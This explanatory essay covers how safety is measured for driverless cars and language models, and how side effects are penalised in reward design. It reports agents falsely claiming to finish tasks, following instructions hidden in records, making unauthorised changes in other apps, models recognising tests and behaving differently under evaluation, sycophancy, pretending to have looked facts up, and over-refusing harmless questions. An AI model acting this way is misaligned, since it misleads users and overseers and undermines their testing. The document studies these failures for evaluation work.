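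A developer can bring all this evidence together in a safety case, a written argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The main claim might be that a car can drive without a human in central Phoenix. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the car detects pedestrians at night and that it stops safely if a sensor fails, each backed by test results. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what such an argument should cover but does not specify a technology or a maximum crash rate. Koopman and Widen explain that standards of this type require developers to look for hazards, analyse and reduce the risks, and consider failures that could defeat several safeguards at once. They add that the United States, unusually for a safety-critical industry, does not make carmakers follow their own industry's safety standards.

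The main weakness of a safety case is that its author is the company that wants to release the car. The argument can look complete and still omit a hazard nobody thought of. But a developer that relies on near misses must at least explain in writing why near misses should predict injuries, and an outside assessor can then challenge that explanation.

### Why public reports cannot rank companies

A safety case covers one company's car, but people also want to know which company's cars are safest. Two sets of American public records seem to allow that comparison. For years, California required companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report their mileage and disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system gave up control or the human in the seat took over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies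 to report crashes under its Standing General Order.

A ranking based on these records would be misleading, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Regulators collected the data to monitor companies and investigate incidents, and the California authorities themselves describe the disengagement reports as records of individual companies rather than comparisons between them. Lin and colleagues identify four kinds of mismatch between such data and a claim that one system is safer than another.

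A *construct mismatch* occurs when a metric counts something other than the quality people care about. For example, a disengagement can happen without a crash or even a mistake. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, but its trial will probably be safer.

An *exposure mismatch* arises when nobody knows how much opportunity there was for the event to occur. The federal crash reports do not include miles driven. A company with 100 crashes may have driven 50 million miles, and one with 20 crashes only one million.

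A *domain mismatch* arises when the systems being compared work in different conditions. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets its cars use, against 1.95 in Phoenix. If one company's cars had a rate of 3 in San Francisco and another's had a rate of 2 in Phoenix, the Phoenix company would rank as safer. Yet its cars would have a slightly higher crash rate than local human drivers, while the San Francisco company's cars would have less than half the rate of human drivers there.

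Finally, a *capture mismatch* comes from the way events get into the data. Companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified, and several reports may describe the same incident. Lin and colleagues also discuss control of the data under this heading. The operator usually has the best records of mileage and failures, and the most to gain from a good result. They would still include operators, because the analysis might be impossible without them, but they want the methods to be open and outsiders to be able to repeat the work.

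Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time, because California has recently replaced the disengagement system with broader reporting rules.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of what has to be true before operating data can support a particular claim. The evaluator starts with the claim and works back to the data it requires. For a driverless taxi operator in London, the contract might look like this:

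| Mismatch | What the contract specifies | A possible London version |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The quality being judged and the outcome that represents it | Safety, represented by crashes in which anyone is injured |
| Exposure | The denominator | All miles without a human driver, including empty ones |
| Domain | Where and when the claim applies | Inner London streets at all hours, but not motorways |
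| Capture | How events are recorded, who can see the data and how the comparison group is chosen | Video of every contact, logs open to an independent auditor, and private hire drivers on the same streets as the baseline |

The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that regulators who use it make better decisions. It also cannot supply mileage data that a company declines to publish. But the operator and the city would know before the service began which records they had to keep.

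### The record so far

The best independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It took the driverless cars' crashes from federal reports and the human drivers' crashes from state police databases. The two sources define a crash differently, and robotaxi companies must report minor scrapes that human drivers often tell nobody about. So the researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

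Researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, and judged only 22 per cent of them likely to be police-reportable, according to Carrier Management (2026). Of those likely reportable crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars, 50 Cruise's and 10 Zoox's. Mileage was available only for Waymo, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

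The gap is too large to be due to chance. With 64 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, still well under half the human rate. The method probably also favours the human drivers, because it counts every Waymo crash that should have been reported but only the human crashes that were. However, the researchers had to make a judgement about each crash, and they say that reading the reports one by one will be unsustainable as fleets grow.

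Waymo's own figures, updated in September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June. They show 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death. Waymo also takes its crash data from the federal reports, and compares them with police data from the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and leaves out motorways. Its results for individual cities differ from the IIHS results that ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports.

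| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| All cities studied | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

One of the IIHS researchers said there was too little data from Austin for an accurate comparison. San Francisco's results are more puzzling, because they show the smallest clear improvement in one column and the largest in the other. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. If San Francisco's drivers seldom report minor crashes, the human baseline there is too low and the driverless cars look worse than they should. Underreporting would affect the injury-crash comparison less, because people report those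 crashes more often. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and Waymo found 82 per cent fewer. This close agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both relied on the same federal reports and on Waymo's mileage.

Waymo's result also depends on an adjustment for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Robotaxis also often drive empty, which could lower their injury rate because there is nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Neither the adjustment nor the empty trips seems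 enough to overturn the result.

For deaths, Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths. At the rate they used, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no deaths about one time in twenty, and one death or none about one time in five. So a single death would leave open whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category, and it acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result.

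The national death rate is also a poor baseline for a robotaxi. It covers rural roads and motorways as well as city streets, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the national crash rate would therefore make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it was.

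Waymo has driven enough miles to show that its fleet is not ten times as deadly as the average driver, since such a fleet would have had about thirty deaths by now. The figures for serious injuries are more informative. They imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The count of 3 could still rise, because Waymo leaves a case out until it has the police report. Even so, a fleet with so few serious injuries probably kills people less often than human drivers do, though this inference would be wrong if the fleet had a rare fault that tended to kill rather than injure.

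None of this can be assumed to hold for another company's cars, or for Waymo's own cars in London.

### Fewer casualties, but whose?

Many in the industry would consider it enough if the evidence showed that driverless cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. In 2017 a German government ethics commission proposed that automated cars should cause less harm than human driving does, a standard now known as positive risk balance. People often use the term more loosely to mean no more risk than human driving.

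Even this modest standard needs a fair comparison. The human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic brakes. Koopman and Widen use the term "risk subsidy" for the way a new car's safety equipment could hide bad driving by its computer. If automatic emergency braking cuts crashes by 30 per cent and the computer driver then raises them by 20 per cent, the car still crashes less than average (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84), although it would be safer with the computer driver off. Some evidence suggests that this does not explain Waymo's record. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims for recent human-driven models, and found 90 per cent fewer for the driverless cars. The reduction against all human-driven cars was 92 per cent, so newer equipment accounts for very little of it.

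Koopman and Widen's main objection is that a net figure can fall while some people become less safe. In a hypothetical city, 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die each year. Driverless cars reduce deaths in cars to 40 but raise pedestrian deaths to 30. Total deaths fall by 30 per cent, which satisfies positive risk balance, but pedestrians, who may never have ridden in one of the cars, are now 50 per cent more likely to die. Koopman and Widen argue that the public is unlikely to accept this, especially if the extra risk falls on children, disabled people or others who are already vulnerable. A European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles took a similar position in 2020.

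So far, Waymo's figures show no such transfer. Its cars had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 82 per cent fewer that injured motorcyclists, reductions as large as the overall one. Koopman and Widen also worried that cautious robotaxis might brake unexpectedly and cause other drivers to run into them, while the company blamed the driver behind. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of cars driven by humans. Both objections are still good reasons to check each group of road users and each type of crash separately, since another fleet might not do so well.

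Forty years of careful driving do not excuse a driver in court who runs a red light and kills someone. Koopman and Widen think a good average safety record should not excuse a computer driver or its maker either. Crash statistics also miss bad driving that hurts nobody. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, complained to ABC7 San Francisco that the IIHS comparison does not count such incidents. He is right, and that is a reason to measure traffic blockages as well, but it does not cast doubt on the crash figures.

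Koopman therefore treats positive risk balance as one requirement among several. He also requires a fleet to avoid raising the risk to any identifiable group of road users, obey the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to, and drive defensively. Doing very well on one requirement cannot make up for failing another.

The usual reply is that extra requirements take time to meet, and people die in the meantime. Kalra made a version of this argument in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Ten thousand cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks, but too strict a standard might keep them off the road, and the evidence would never be collected. Another RAND report, Kalra and Groves's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), modelled the choice between releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers and waiting for much better ones, and found that early release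 would prevent more harm. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state road safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

Deploying automated vehicles early could save many lives if they are already safer than human drivers, but no company can yet show that its cars cause fewer deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If cars only 10 per cent safer than human drivers took over a tenth of all driving, each year of earlier deployment would prevent roughly 400 deaths. Koopman and Widen add that releasing immature cars puts people at risk today for the benefit of people later on, who may never receive it if the technology disappoints. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona,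 long before a fleet of that size driven by humans would have been expected to kill anyone.

The two sides probably disagree more in principle than they need to in practice, because the harm from waiting depends on the size of the fleet. Human driving would have led to only about three deaths over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so keeping a small, untested fleet small for another year leads to few additional deaths. It is harder to justify holding back a fleet that has already driven hundreds of millions of miles with far fewer injuries than human drivers, since Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes.

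Suppose London began with 200 driverless taxis, each driving 40,000 miles a year, for a total of 8 million miles. At the rates Waymo reports for its American cities, human drivers would have about 30 injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about 5. London's rates will differ, but a gap like that would be clear within a year, and Transport for London could use it to decide whether to accept a larger fleet. But it would learn almost nothing directly about deaths. British drivers average one death every 192 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as they are would average one every 24 years.

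## Do tests before release predict how a language model behaves afterwards?

A company testing a language model can collect a million answers before release without endangering anyone, so, unlike a robotaxi company, it rarely runs short of data. But it doesn't know what people will ask the model after release, or in what circumstances. The evidence so far suggests that developers can roughly forecast how often a model will misbehave, and that tests built from real conversations give better forecasts than the usual tests.

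### What a safety evaluation involves

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not of its capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the results to decide whether a model is ready, which safeguards to release with it and what to work on next. When the company calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on a set of these tests.

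*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes through the steps of an evaluation. It mainly concerns capability tests, but most of it applies to safety tests too. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to the network, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

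Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot will give dangerous advice about medicine doses. The team first defines a failure, such as recommending more than the safe maximum. It should probably also count a refusal to answer a parent's ordinary question about a feverish child as a failure, because otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks evaluators to measure both harm and excessive refusal.

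The team then writes or collects, say, 1,000 varied questions and keeps them private so they don't end up in training data. It runs the chatbot under conditions close to the real product's, with the same standing instructions and tools.

Another language model usually grades the answers using written rules. The network recommends checking this grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The check matters most when the harm is rare. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.2 per cent of its answers, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe answers. The team would measure a rate of about 1.2 per cent, six times the true rate, because five of every six flagged answers would be safe.

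Finally, the team reports the failure rate and its uncertainty. Twelve failures in 1,000 answers is a rate of 1.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.1 per cent. With no failures, the team could conclude only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent (3 ÷ 1,000), by the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for miles. If the team had asked 250 questions four times each, the interval should be wider, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust a result. Here that would include where the questions came from and how often the grader was wrong.

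The confidence interval accounts only for chance. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating a safety evaluation like any other experiment, and asking what it measured and which claims the measurement supports. The developer in this example wants to make a claim about how often its chatbot will fail on the public's questions, but has measured only how often it fails on questions the team thought of.

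### Test questions and real questions

Developers often choose test questions because they are difficult. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, is taken from real conversations in which a model misbehaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked how well this set had predicted the behaviour of OpenAI's models. They looked at whether several kinds of forbidden content, such as sexual material, each became more or less common when a new model replaced the old one. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test scores had predicted the right direction 54 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

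One possible reason is how developers pick such questions. If they choose questions that earlier models failed, a new model that fails just as often, but on different questions, will tend to look better than it is. The mix of questions also differs from ordinary use, so a model could improve on the hardest thousand requests while getting slightly worse on the millions of easy ones.

Hard questions are still the best way to find out whether a safeguard holds when someone tries to get round it, and Williams and colleagues would keep them for that purpose. But hard questions are a poor way to predict how often a failure will happen.

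### The same task in a less helpful world

Software agents depend on their surroundings as well as on the request. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks from an existing benchmark in which an agent uses nine simulated apps, such as email and a payment service. They left the tasks alone and added up to four everyday hazards to the apps:

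- Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task. For example, the user has chosen a new password, and a friend emails to suggest a different one.
- A record that the agent has to read contains an instruction to do something unrelated.
- A message asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- An action fails with an error that leaves it unclear whether, say, a payment went through.

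They called this test BACKDROP and ran 16 models on it. The average pass rate fell from 69.5 per cent to 31.3 per cent, or 38.2 points, when all the hazards were present. These are the results for the five models that did best on the original tasks:

| | Original tasks passed | Passed with all the hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4% | 45.8% |
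| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 72.5% |

A buyer who chose by the first column would have ranked GPT-6 Astra last of these five, though it performed best of all 16 models when the hazards were present. The five strongest models lost about 50 per cent of their original passes and the five weakest about 56 per cent, so the proportional losses were similar. Lia and Dipta emphasise that the strongest models lost the most, which is true in percentage points.

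Requests from other people did the most damage. Alone, they cost the average model 42 per cent of the tasks it had passed, compared with 10 per cent for instructions hidden in records, which security researchers have studied far more. Agents also tended to report success when they had failed. The share of runs in which an agent claimed to have finished an unfinished task, or to have done something it hadn't, rose from 27 to 61 per cent. A user who relied on the agent's own report would often not learn that anything had gone wrong. (Some runs also left unauthorised changes in other apps, which is a matter of side effects.)

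BACKDROP measures how often agents fail when they meet a hazard, but not how often they meet one, so the fall of 38 points does not predict how often agents will fail in ordinary use. Nobody seems to know how many real tasks involve a friend with a rival password, and few can involve all four hazards. The results also depend on how Lia and Dipta wrote the hazards. Hidden instructions turned 3.6 per cent of passes into failures when they were in an email, and 24.3 per cent when they were in a text message. Still, a developer that tests an agent only in apps without such hazards should treat the score as an upper limit.

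*Best Practice* tells evaluators to imitate real conditions as far as practical, but this is harder for a complete product than for a model alone. AISI reports a consensus in the field that evaluators should test whole systems, but no consensus yet on how to do it.

### Right once and right every time

A model may answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, even when the question and the setting stay the same. To measure this, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, asked 18 models each of 544 questions six times. Most people find the questions easy. One, for example, asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in a group differ only in details such as names or layout.

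The five best models answered correctly on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. On this measure, the five models averaged only 86 per cent.

Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a group six times. It gets three of them right every time and the fourth right five times, so 23 of its 24 answers, or 96 per cent, are correct. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the fourth question, and only five of them avoid the mistake. The model's score for the group is therefore 5 ÷ 15, or a third.

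Small differences between models on single tries also grow when consistency is measured. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries but 29.4 points behind on consistency. Some of Opus's failures were refusals to answer harmless questions, which the researchers counted as errors.

GPT-6.2 Astra made most of its mistakes on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. It therefore gave 16 right answers in a row 92 per cent of the time, whereas random mistakes at its 97.8 per cent accuracy would have made that figure about 70 per cent (0.978¹⁶). A developer can find such consistent mistakes by asking each question once, and can warn users about them. Across all the models, though, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

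Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their figures overstate how often models fail easy questions in general. None of the questions is about safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to a particular question one time in a hundred will probably pass a test that asks it once. If a hundred people ask the question, the chance that at least one of them gets a dangerous answer is 63 per cent.

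### When a model recognises a test

A model might behave better when its input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each type of test, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The cues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

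Recognising a test when asked is different from raising the possibility unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning the model writes before answering. In tests of whether it would deceive its overseers or cheat at a task, between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of transcripts contained an explicit statement that its conduct was being tested, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations, or about one in 5,600. Broader reasoning about how its work might be checked appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of transcripts from the same tests and 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

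Some of this gap must come from the subject matter, since a request for a recipe is unlikely to prompt reasoning about oversight. These figures also don't measure how much better the model behaved because it had detected the test. But the researchers found that such reasoning affected its decisions more often in the tests than in simulated ordinary use, so a low rate of deception in an obvious test is weak evidence about deception elsewhere.

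Making tests more realistic has only partly stopped models from recognising them. After AISI improved the software environment in which it runs tests, models could no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks there from real use. But when asked, they could still identify the tests of their conduct, probably because those tests involve situations that seldom arise in real use, even when details such as the file system are realistic.

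### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can do well in tests before release and still have a problem that users notice within days, as happened with OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some relied on it for very personal advice.

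Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mainly covered harm by malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the new version.

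Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt "slightly off". Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. The test results conflicted with the testers' impressions, and OpenAI based its decision on the test results.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

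OpenAI thinks the problem came from a combination of several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting the fault.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the decision was based on testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

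These changes are sensible, but the case is limited evidence for trusting testers' impressions, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, testers' unease isn't enough to decide whether to release one. The company can still use it to choose what to measure next. In this case, counting flattering replies for a few days would probably have shown whether the testers were right.

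### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid guessing what people will ask. They took people's past conversations with an older ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. A grader counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and those rates became the forecast. After the release, the same grader measured the rates in real conversations with the new model.

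The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the kinds of forbidden content that the hard questions cover, the new method predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the hard questions. It was right 84 per cent of the time when the study also included misbehaviour that the hard questions don't cover, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. The 92 and 84 per cent figures leave out rates that changed by a factor of less than 1.5.

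The forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale (1 would be perfect), but a forecast of no change could also score well on this measure, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a forecast of no change for GPT-5.4, using predictions they had fixed before seeing the results, though after the model's release. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and no better overall. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially, but a developer can't know in advance which those will be.

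The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had looked something up. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

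GPT-5.2 labelled simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones, presumably because real people had written the simulated ones too.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix:

- **Old conversations can't show new uses.** If a new model can control a computer and the old one couldn't, no earlier user will have asked for that.
- **Rare disasters will usually be missing.** A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.
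- **Agents act on things outside the conversation.** Letting an untested model loose on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model imitate the replies of the tools. With enough background information, the imitation was good enough that a model asked to pick out the real version did no better than chance.
- **The same grader measures both rates.** If it overlooks a kind of deception, it will do so before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate.

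Outsiders also lack the private conversations. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The estimates could still distinguish common problems from rare ones, but they were not a reliable guide to which of two models would behave better, as they were right only 64 per cent of the time.

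### Starting with a few users

A developer can check a forecast by releasing the model to a small share of users first. For calculator hacking, the first 100,000 replies would have contained about 35 cases instead of the two the simulation predicted. OpenAI could have seen the error almost at once, before most people had the model.

For rarer failures, a small release gives the developer time to react. Suppose 500 million people each have one conversation a week, and one conversation in 10 million goes badly wrong. A full release would produce about 50 bad cases a week, and a release to 1 per cent of users would produce about one every two weeks. The GPT-4o update was in service for about five days, from the start of its release to the end of its withdrawal. In that time, the full release would produce about 36 bad cases, and the small one would probably produce none. But a company might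 then expand the release before it had seen the failure.

A small release works only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test was a small release, and it made the company more confident in a bad update. The choice of users also matters, because volunteers for early versions are likely to be enthusiasts who know what a chatbot gets wrong and may be less likely than other people to follow its bad advice.

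Comparing models at different times can also mislead. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than they changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from adjustments OpenAI made during that time, and some perhaps from changes in what people asked. A developer that compares this week's new model with last month's old one could therefore mistake a change in users' requests, such as at the start of a school term, for a change in the model. Running both models in the same week, with users assigned at random, avoids this.

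A trial of a week or two can't measure harm that builds up slowly. A person may take months to become dependent on a chatbot, and each conversation in that time could pass every test. OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT when it released the April update, but had not made this work part of its release process.

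## How are a system's side effects on its surroundings measured?

A system can do exactly what its user asked and still damage something the user never mentioned. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this with a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room where a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot gains nothing by sparing the vase, so it will probably knock it over. The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list everything in a room that the robot should leave alone.

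Testers have the same problem, because if they check only the vase, they can miss damage to the wall. From 2016, researchers working with simulated robots tried to measure how much a system had changed its surroundings overall, without deciding beforehand which changes were bad. Recent tests of software agents usually either list what the agent may change or check particular things it should leave intact.

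### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide any general measure of impact into two choices. One is the baseline, which here is a state of the world. The other is a deviation, a number for how far the actual state is from the baseline. During training, the agent's score at each step is

r − β × d(s, s′),

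where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation between them, and β sets how heavily the deviation counts. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for an omelette has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty. Walking round a vase costs only a little time, so a moderate β is enough to make the robot do it. A tester can also use d on its own, to measure how much a finished agent disturbs.

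The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalised for every difference from this state would resist changes made by nature or people. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer and a robot's only task is to reach a certain square. With this baseline and either of their two main deviation measures, the robot took the dish off the belt, because the world could never return to its starting state once the customer had eaten it.

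The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates a different bad incentive. Suppose a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so a whole vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty is 2 points a step and 20 steps remain, a robot that saves the vase and then stands still ends up with 50 − 40 = 10 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after five steps, the penalties stop and the robot ends up with 50 − 10 = 40. These penalties are made up, but Krakovna and colleagues saw this behavior, which they call offsetting, under most of the deviation measures they tried with this baseline.

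*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids offsetting with a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. Keeping it off the belt then adds no penalty, but putting it back would add another. The tester has to simulate the next several steps with and without the action, because the vase would still be whole when the robot set it back on the belt.

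Stepwise inaction passed both of these tests, but it relies on inaction being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent driving the car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Similarly, stopping is the closest a driverless taxi can come to doing nothing, but stopping in front of a fire engine causes harm.

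A city measuring whether driverless taxis slow its buses also has to choose a baseline. If Transport for London compares this year's journey times with last year's, it uses a starting-state baseline and may blame the taxis for delays caused by roadworks. An inaction baseline would be fairer, but the city can't observe how long journeys would have taken without the taxis. It would have to estimate those times, perhaps from similar routes that the taxis don't serve.

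### Choosing a deviation

An obvious measure of deviation is whether the agent could still return the world to the baseline, but this gives the same result for one broken vase as for a hundred. It also fails in a small puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments. A robot has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where the box is stuck for good, or to one side, where the robot can still move it. Even after the sideways push, the robot can't restore the exact starting position, because pushing the box back leaves the robot on the other side of it from where it started. The measure therefore penalizes both pushes equally, and in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments the robot took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner.

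Their alternative is *relative reachability*, the average, over all possible states, of how much less reachable each has become than it would be under the baseline:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

The sum runs over all N states x. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x, and 0 if it can't. Another version gives a lower value to states that take longer to reach.

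Suppose the robot moves on a grid of two rows and three columns. It starts in the top left square, its goal is the top right, and the vase stands between them. The vase can be whole, with the robot in any of the other five squares, or broken, with the robot in any of the six. That makes 11 states, and at the start the robot can reach them all. If it walks through the vase, it can then reach only the six states in which the vase is broken, so d is 5/11, or about 0.45. If it goes around the vase along the bottom row, it can still reach all 11, so d is 0.

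Turner and colleagues instead use *attainable utility*, the average change in how well the agent could pursue other goals:

d = (1/M) × Σ |V(s′, g) − V(s, g)|.

The sum is over M other goals g, and V(s, g) is the best result the agent could achieve on goal g from state s. Suppose there are four other goals, each worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it: standing in the top left square, standing in the top right, standing in the middle of the top row, and showing a visitor a whole vase. Breaking the vase makes only the last goal impossible, so d is 1/4.

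In this table, the robot earns 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each move. β is 10, and with a stepwise baseline the penalty for the vase applies once, when it breaks.

| | Through the vase | Round it |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 2 | 4 |
| Score for the task | 8 | 6 |
| Relative reachability | 5/11 | 0 |
| Total with that penalty | 3.5 | 6 |
| Attainable utility | 1/4 | 0 |
| Total with that penalty | 5.5 | 6 |

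The robot breaks the vase when there is no penalty for side effects. It goes around the vase if the penalty's weight, β, is above 4.4 for relative reachability or above 8 for attainable utility. No formula gives the right value of β. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a β so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does its job.

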